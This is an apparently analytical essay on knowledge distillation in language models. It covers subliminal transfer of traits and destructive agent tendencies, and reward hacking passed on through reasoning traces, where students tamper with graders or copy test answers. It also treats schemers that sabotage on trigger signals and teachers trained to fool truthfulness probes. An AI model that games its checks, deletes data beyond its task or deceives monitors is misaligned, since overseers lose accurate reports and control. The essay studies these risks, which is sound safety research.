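Some transfer occurs between model families. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a million number lists generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. Llama named the cat in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterwards. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named it in 57% to 80%. Different models may have enough in common for a weak signal to transfer.

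Ordinary prose carries traits between model families more easily, perhaps because it is hard to remove every hint of a trait. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher that strongly favors something, such as Catholicism, answers everyday requests. Rules and an AI judge then remove any answer that seems to refer to the favored subject. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 remaining answers still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they regenerated the data and filtered it with a different judge, students named Catholicism about half as often. Much of the apparently hidden influence therefore came from faint but readable content.

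A selection of examples can also carry a trait that no single example shows. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes subsets of an existing collection of human and AI preferences, chosen because a teacher given a certain instruction would favour them. Training on these subsets made several models more sycophantic or more misaligned.

Selection may matter for agents as well. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts. They then had it write plans for harmless tasks, such as recording test results, and discarded every plan that mentioned anything destructive. They tested the students on ambiguous tasks where deletion was possible but unnecessary. All teachers and students in the table started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

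| Model | Chose a destructive action first, single plan | Chose a destructive action first, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Student of a teacher trained to use reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Student of the teacher trained to delete | 35.5% | 24.9% |

Part of the effect in single plans came from the teachers' terse style, which led students to act at once. In the longer test, where students could investigate before acting, the control students behaved much like the original model, but the deleting teacher's student did not. Results varied widely between runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% in the single-plan test.

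The actions in the surviving plans were milder than those in the control plans, so a student that copied them should have become more cautious. But the filter had removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and almost none of the controls', so the deleting teacher had few or no plans left for some tasks. Dang and colleagues suggest that these gaps may pass the tendency to the student. The gaps cannot fully explain it, because the tendency also passed between larger models whose plans mostly survived the filter.

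A Qwen student of the Llama teacher had an average rate of 25.5% across three runs, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model. One run had a rate of only 3.6%, so this is weak evidence of transfer between model families.

### Suppressed abilities that do not reach the student

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied a case where a student did not fully inherit its teacher's hidden ability. Unlearning methods train a model to stop showing an unwanted ability, but they usually only suppress it, and a little further training brings it back. Lee and colleagues pretrained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean and then suppressed its Korean. When they trained the suppressed model on Korean text, it recovered the language quickly. They also trained a student with random initial weights to match the suppressed model's outputs. When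 trained on Korean text, this student learned the language much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on it.

Another of their experiments isolates the effect of the starting weights. Two students, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights, learned to match the outputs of a model trained only on English. Both ended up with outputs almost identical to their teacher's on English and Korean text. When the researchers then trained them on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model learned it far faster, because it had kept knowledge of Korean that its outputs no longer showed.

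This is compatible with subliminal learning. A teacher's preference for owls slightly changes the number lists it produces, and training on those lists moves a student with the teacher's original weights towards the same preference. Suppressed Korean has little effect on the teacher's outputs, and a student with random starting weights has no Korean to revive. The theorem also covers only how the teacher has changed since the shared starting point. If the teacher changed by suppressing Korean, a student with the same starting weights moves towards suppressing it too, and can do so without losing its knowledge of the language.

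Lee and colleagues also tried starting points between these extremes. They mixed random noise into a copy of the suppressed model's weights, then distilled the suppressed model into that copy. More noise made the student slower to relearn the unwanted ability but increased the compute needed for distillation.

The R1 students started from Qwen and Llama models, not from random weights or their teacher's weights. These findings suggest that the students would not have inherited an ability of DeepSeek's model that never affected its traces. A dormant ability of those original Qwen or Llama models could easily have survived. Lee and colleagues tested languages, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, so we don't know whether a dormant goal would behave the same way.

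### Students of teachers that exploit their grading

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get rewards without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that checks its work. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined whether students pick this up from traces. Their tasks were arithmetic puzzles that a model could pass either by finding a solution or by interfering with the check. They collected about 16,000 traces from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, although nobody had asked the model to cheat.

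The students almost never cheated immediately after training on these traces. This is roughly what prediction would produce, since a perfect predictor of the traces would cheat about 1.2% of the time. The researchers then gave the students reinforcement learning with the same flawed check. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles, although the same reinforcement learning had not led it to cheat without the traces. Reinforcement learning increases whatever behavior earns a reward, and the traces had made cheating just likely enough to occur and be rewarded. However, Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated.

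The cheating also spread beyond what the traces had shown. On a separate set of programming problems, the share of passing solutions that exploited the tests rose from 3% to 38% for the same Qwen model. Most of these exploits copied expected answers from visible tests, whereas on the puzzles the model had interfered with the check itself. One explanation, based on the persona selection model, is that a writer who cheats in one way is more likely to cheat in others.

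Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating trace before training the Qwen student. The student then hardly cheated during the same reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, so the remaining traces don't seem to have passed on o4-mini's occasional cheating. But o4-mini and Qwen come from different model families, so subliminal learning would have been weak at best. A harder test would remove the visible cheating from the traces of a teacher that cheats often and shares the student's starting weights.

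Dishonest traces are difficult to filter out in practice. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports experiments with two filters meant to select honest traces from models that were learning to exploit a loophole. With the better filter, 88% of the selected traces passed a test for genuine reasoning, compared with 71% for the other. In one comparison, fine-tuning on traces chosen by the weaker filter lowered a model's score from 19.6% to 15.4%.

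A filter that checks only answers, like DeepSeek's, keeps any trace with an exploit that fools the check. Khalifa and colleagues note that mathematics problems with known answers offer little to exploit. If Dev2 had learned to exploit its test cases, the risk for the R1 students would therefore lie mainly in the 211,000 code samples.

### Is the student a neutral forecaster?

A defender of predictor theory could describe subliminal learning as ordinary inference, in which the student uses the number lists as evidence that their author loves cats and then answers as that author would. This may explain some of the transfer through prose, where words such as "reverence" are real evidence about the writer.

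It fits the experiments with numbers less well. Feng and colleagues trained students for 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists. The students' predictions of new lists stopped improving within a few passes, but their preference for cats kept growing. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students trained with LoRA on its number lists acquired this habit and unrestricted students did not, although both groups matched the teacher's probabilities equally well. The digit-reading network matched its teacher just as closely after the researchers blocked the hidden ability. In all three cases, the trait was a by-product of how training changed the weights, and the student did not need it to predict the data.

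A student from any model family can pick up a habit that is visible in the traces, even if it appears in only one trace in 80. It can also pick up a bias in how the examples were worded or selected. A tendency that shows only as small shifts in unrelated outputs passes mainly between models that share starting weights. The R1 students were therefore exposed mostly to the habits and biases in DeepSeek's data, while Dev3 could have inherited both kinds of tendency.

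Both kinds of student have dispositions beyond those their traces support. A student related to its teacher can acquire side effects of the teacher's training, and an unrelated one still has dispositions from its own earlier training. The student's loss on the traces doesn't show either of these, so an audit has to examine its starting model and its behaviour on other tasks as well as the traces.

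## Outside the traces, would a predictor of an agent act like the agent?

In situations that the traces cover thoroughly, a perfect predictor of an agent gives every continuation the same probability as the agent does, so no test in those situations can tell them apart. They may differ in situations the traces don't cover. A student can reach such a situation because someone gives it an unfamiliar task, or because its own mistakes lead to a situation its teacher would not have reached.

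### What behaviour in one environment reveals about another

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can learn about an agent's future choices from its past ones. They assume the agent has an internal model of the world and chooses whatever that model predicts will bring the most utility. They also assume the model correctly predicts the results of every choice in the original environment. The observer sees the choices and their results but not the model.

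In the main example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Patients come in five equally common types that nobody can tell apart. Two types have good blood pressure, and A helps one of them while B helps both. Among the other three types, A and B each help one. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure.

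The past data don't show how the other three types respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Two internal models can therefore make the same predictions on all the data but lead to opposite treatments.

| | Patients helped by A | Patients helped by B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, model that favours B | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, model that favours A | 80% | 40% |

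The preference gap is the difference in expected utility between two choices, according to the AI's own model. In the worst case for B, the second drug makes B useless for the three unobserved types and makes A work for all of them. B then helps 40% of patients and A helps 80%, a gap of −0.4. In the worst case for A, A helps 20% and B helps 100%, a gap of −0.8. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the lowest possible gap in favour of the other is above zero. Here both are negative, so the AI might choose either.

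Prediction is easier when the new situation was already common. Suppose 90% of patients had good blood pressure to begin with, and the treatments worked in that group as before. Among patients taking the second drug, B would help at least 90% and A at most 55%, so the observer could be sure the AI would not choose A.

Bellot and colleagues prove that data from several environments narrow the range further. But if the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, the bound falls to −1, the same as with no data. The bounds also loosen if the AI pursues something slightly different from the measured utility. If its own standard counts at least 90% of the successful treatments as successes, the bounds become −0.64 and −0.82.

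An R1 student is in a similar position to this observer but has less information, because the traces do not state the teacher's rewards. Many possible rewards fit the same behaviour. As the medical example shows, even someone who knows an agent's goal exactly may be unable to predict its choices, because its beliefs about the world could differ in ways that have never affected its choices before.

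These are worst cases, however, not weighted by how plausible each internal model is. The traces also contain written reasoning, which can reveal some of the teacher's beliefs. A doctor who writes "B works by lowering blood pressure" tells us something that the choice of B alone would not. And a new competition problem hardly changes the environment in this sense, because arithmetic still works the same way. The result matters more for situations unlike anything in DeepSeek's data, such as one where the model controls a company's servers.

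### One teacher or many possible teachers

If many agents fit the traces, a predictor by mechanism would spread its probability over them. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers whether this could make a student safer than its teacher. In the post's scenario, a powerful model may be a schemer, meaning that it behaves well for now so that it can pursue other goals later. Its developers train a weaker model, which they trust, to imitate it. The main hope is that they can choose and filter the training text to convey the teacher's abilities without its faults.

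A more speculative hope is that the student would behave like a random sample from many possible agents that all act alike on the training text. Suppose that ten schemers fit the text, and each would sabotage its work on seeing a different signal. If the developers test the teacher with one of these signals, they have a 10% chance of choosing the one that triggers sabotage, and repeating the test with that signal doesn't help. A student that picks one of the ten schemers afresh on each run would sabotage 10% of runs on any of the signals, which matches the teacher's average across all ten. Fifty runs with a single signal would have a 99.5% chance of exposing it.

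Redwood Research gives two further reasons to prefer such a student. Some of the possible schemers would have poor strategies that people could detect. And a schemer that the network merely predicts could not directly control the network's internal activity, or how the network changes when trained on something else.

The post also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that the exact distribution of the traces may identify the teacher very closely. DeepSeek's samples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Suppose an ideal Bayesian predictor compares the true teacher with a rival whose probabilities fit worse by only 0.00000001 per token. By the end of the data, the odds against the rival exceed a billion billion to one. The predictor would therefore rule out any agent that doesn't write almost exactly like the teacher, and an agent with different aims may well write slightly differently even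 about mathematics. The student could then predict with confidence what this particular teacher would do elsewhere, including any rare act of sabotage. Gradient descent might even give the student much the same internal structure as the teacher.

A real student falls far short of this ideal, particularly a small one that sees each trace two or three times. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that faint signs of a teacher's character affect mainly students that share its starting weights. Unfortunately, the post's central case is distillation into the teacher's own base model, so the student does share them. Starting from an unrelated model would weaken this effect but might require more training.

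There is modest evidence that students also come to process text more like their teachers. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model on traces from the 7-billion-parameter R1 student, which served as the teacher. They ranked the sentences of each trace by how much attention each model gave them. The correlation between the two models' rankings rose from 0.70 to 0.78 after training. Most of the agreement existed before training, and models can attend to the same sentences for different reasons, so this does not show that the student would behave like its teacher in new situations.

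### Would a copy be as adversarial as the original?

Participants in an online discussion of predictive models considered a student that matches its teacher's outputs perfectly. In their example, developers reward the teacher for looking truthful to a probe that reads its internal activity, then train the student to predict the teacher's text without using the probe. One participant expected the probe to rate the teacher as more truthful than the student, even though they write the same things, because the teacher's reward favoured weights that mislead the probe and the student's loss did not.

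The same participant claimed more generally that if a pure predictor began to pursue a goal of its own, its probabilities would depart from the true frequencies, and the prediction loss would correct them. *FAQ*, an essay about what it calls "goal agnostic" systems, similarly argues that an ideal predictor has no incentive by default to act on the world, because its values concern only its output, which it controls completely.

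A critic in the discussion replied that we know what training optimised each model for, but not what either model is optimising. Both models produce text that tends to have certain effects, so calling only one of them a fighter seemed to the critic like anthropomorphism.

The point about the probe seems right to me only as a point about inspection. It gives a reason to expect accurate probe readings from a student even if its teacher learned to defeat the probe. That doesn't mean we should expect the student to behave better, because text that persuades somebody to do something harmful has the same effect whichever network wrote it. The point also applies only weakly to the R1 students, since DeepSeek's rewards scored only what the teacher wrote and put no direct pressure on its internal activity.

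The argument that the loss would correct the student has a larger gap. The loss corrects departures from the training text, but in distillation that text comes from a system that may be pursuing a goal. A student that acquired the same goal would predict the text well, so the loss would have nothing to correct. The loss also corrects nothing in situations the traces omit.

### Mistakes that compound

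During off-policy training, the student always continues text that its teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this difference can make a good predictor act poorly. If a learner errs with probability ε at each step of the expert's path, it can make as many as T²ε errors in expectation over T steps of its own. One error can put the learner in a situation that the expert never entered, where it hasn't learned what to do and may keep making errors.

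Suppose a student has a 0.01% chance of error per token and writes a trace of 5,400 tokens, the average length in DeepSeek's data. When it continues the teacher's text, it makes an average of 0.54 errors per trace. If it continues its own text and its first error spoils every later token, an average of about 1,230 tokens per trace are bad, nearly a quarter of the total. The T²ε upper bound is 2,916 bad tokens. If the student instead recovers about ten tokens after each error, five or six tokens per trace are bad on average.

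Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner first trains on the expert's own runs. It then acts for itself, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. The learner's extra loss then grows roughly in proportion to T, as long as the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes with little added loss. On-policy distillation follows the same principle. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad) applies a version with the forward cross-entropy loss to reasoning models and reports better results than ordinary reinforcement learning in science, mathematics and coding.

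The quadratic bound is often too pessimistic for language models. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reanalyses imitation with the logarithmic loss, the loss used in distillation, and assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. If the total reward for a run has a fixed range, as when a whole answer earns 1 or 0, and the same policy applies at every step, the number of runs needed to learn need not grow with their length. Quadratic dependence on length can still be unavoidable when the expert chooses at random and every step has its own reward, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

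If a student's total loss on a trace is on average within 0.02 of the best possible, Pinsker's inequality implies that its chance of a right answer is within 10 percentage points of the teacher's, whatever the trace's length. But the total is a sum over tokens, so on a trace of 5,400 tokens the student's average loss per token would have to be within about 0.000004 of the best possible. The smallest students are unlikely to come that close, and they probably cannot represent the teacher's policy exactly either.

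Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of students going wrong in their own text in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They counted an answer as looping if it repeated some sequence of 30 tokens (words or word fragments) at least 20 times. When the models always wrote the most probable token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers to AIME problems, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A perfect predictor of a teacher would loop no more than the teacher does. At low temperature, which means little randomness in the choice of tokens, the smallest R1 student looped 76% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter one 37%.

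In one example, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that a two-letter word is a sorted pair of letters. When the researchers gave its teacher, QwQ, the text up to the start of the loop, QwQ made substantial progress. The student did not act as its teacher would in that situation.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced the problem with a small network trained on walks through a graph. At each step, the walks moved towards a goal with 70% probability and returned to the start with 30%. One junction had five exits, and the network had trouble learning which was right. A network that cannot distinguish the exits minimises its loss by giving each one 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most probable single action, so a network that always takes the most probable action keeps going back there. When the trained network chose its steps this way, it reached the goal in only 5% of attempts, compared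 with the 20% it would have achieved by picking an exit at random.

Giving each exit 14% is a sensible forecast under uncertainty, but an agent that wanted to reach the goal would try any exit, because going back achieves nothing. We would therefore expect loops if a model took its actions straight from uncertain forecasts. The researchers warn that the graph leaves out much of what happens in real models, and a limited problem solver can get stuck too. More random sampling largely removes the loops, though the students' answers remain longer than their teacher's.

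### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A predictor can also go wrong when it acts, even if it has learned its source perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. If the predictor sees the expert open box 1, it can correctly conclude that the prize is there. When the predictor has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it gives the expert a 50% chance of opening each box and picks at random with those odds. If it picks box 1 and then treats that choice as the expert's, it becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize, although the correct probability is still 50%.

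Their next example has five levers. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a predictor of this expert pulls one lever repeatedly and never wins. Each loss should divide by three the odds that this lever, rather than a given other lever, is the best. But the predictor also treats its own pull as if the expert had chosen it, which multiplies those odds by six, so each losing pull doubles them.

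| Losses in a row on one lever | Predictor's belief that the lever is best | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

In one simulated run published by Ortega and colleagues, the predictor pulled the same wrong lever 19 times out of 20 and won five times. The correct method treats one's own actions as interventions, which are evidence about what they cause but not about what an expert knows. More data or a larger network would not remove the error, because the predictor's forecasts of the expert are already correct. Training can remove it if an expert with the hidden information says what it would have done after each of the predictor's actions, much as in DAgger.

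The error depends on the expert knowing something the predictor does not. For example, a person who writes a date in an encyclopedia has usually looked it up, so a base model makes this error when it guesses a date and continues as if the writer had checked it. Distillation from Dev2 mostly avoids the error, because Dev2 worked from the same text that the student sees. Ortega and colleagues also say that the effect is small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knows.

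Differences in skill could still cause a milder version of this. Suppose a certain kind of algebraic step is right 95% of the time in the filtered traces, but the student gets it right only 70% of the time. If the student cannot check the step, it has learned from the traces to continue as though the step were 95% reliable. It would rely too heavily on its own work, and the effect would be greatest in the smallest students.

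### Tests that could separate a predictor from an agent

In at least four kinds of test, a student that forecasts its teacher should act differently from a student that is an agent seeking right answers.

| Test | If the student forecasts its teacher | If the student seeks right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's habits lead to an error that the student could avoid | It makes the error about as often as the teacher | It avoids the error |
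| The text so far implies a different, weaker author | Its work gets worse | It keeps solving the problem as well as it can |
| Developers change the reward after distillation | It starts to predict a different kind of writer, and the change spreads to other tasks | It may keep seeking right answers where the new reward does not apply |
| The traces contain nothing like the situation | It does what the teacher would probably do, or varies among several possibilities | It does whatever helps to reach the answer |

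DeepSeek's filter makes it hard to test for avoidable errors, because even a perfect predictor of the filtered traces would seldom repeat errors that led to wrong answers. Questions with wrong reference answers would be better test cases, because there the filter kept the teacher's mistakes. Habits that waste effort without changing the answer would also work. R1's students copied some of these, such as continuing to search after finding a solution, which slightly favours the forecaster interpretation. A stricter test would use errors that the starting model rarely made, to show that the student knew enough to avoid them.

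The experiment on Qwen3-32B resembles the test with another author, but it named the character, so role-play could explain the result. A better test would only imply the author, for example by starting the solution in a careless style with a few small mistakes. A forecaster should expect more mistakes, while an agent should correct them.

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) ran a version of the unfamiliar-situation test on three distilled students, including the 7-billion-parameter R1 student, though with new questions of familiar kinds. The questions came from AIME 2024 and a set of graduate-level science questions. For every sentence a student wrote, the researchers compared the probabilities that the student, its teacher and its starting model gave to that sentence. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gave it a much higher probability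 than the starting model did. They called it "boosted" if the teacher and the starting model gave it similar probabilities but the student's was different, usually higher.

Together these two groups made up more than 70% of sentences on average. Sentences from the teacher were especially common near the start, where the student analysed the question and planned its approach. In the two DeepSeek students, the teacher's sentences were also more common in correct answers, while boosted sentences were more common in wrong ones. So the students did not simply return to their old ways of writing on new questions. Both descriptions fit this result, because writing like the teacher usually also leads to a right answer. The method would be more informative on questions where writing like the teacher leads to a wrong one.

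The loops that Pipis and colleagues found are closer to a situation that the traces don't contain. In those loops, the students neither did what their teacher would do nor made progress towards the answer, so neither description fits an imperfect student well.

In at least one experiment, researchers also changed the reward after distillation. Khalifa and colleagues trained a Qwen student, which began cheating on puzzles when reinforcement learning rewarded cheating, and then cheated on programming problems too. This spread fits either a change in the kind of writer the model predicts or an agent that has learned to seek a passing grade, so the experiment mainly shows that a disposition to solve problems honestly gave way when the reward favoured something else.

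Redwood Research suggests a sharper version for a student that imitates a schemer. During distillation, developers would put the label "Potentially misaligned AI:" before the schemer's text and "Fully aligned AI:" before text from a weaker but trustworthy model. They would then apply a small amount of reinforcement learning under the second label. If the student only predicts what the labelled writer would write, it might become more capable under that label while remaining trustworthy. But the scheming could return, because rewarding capable behaviour would favour imitating the schemer, the most capable writer the student knows how to imitate.
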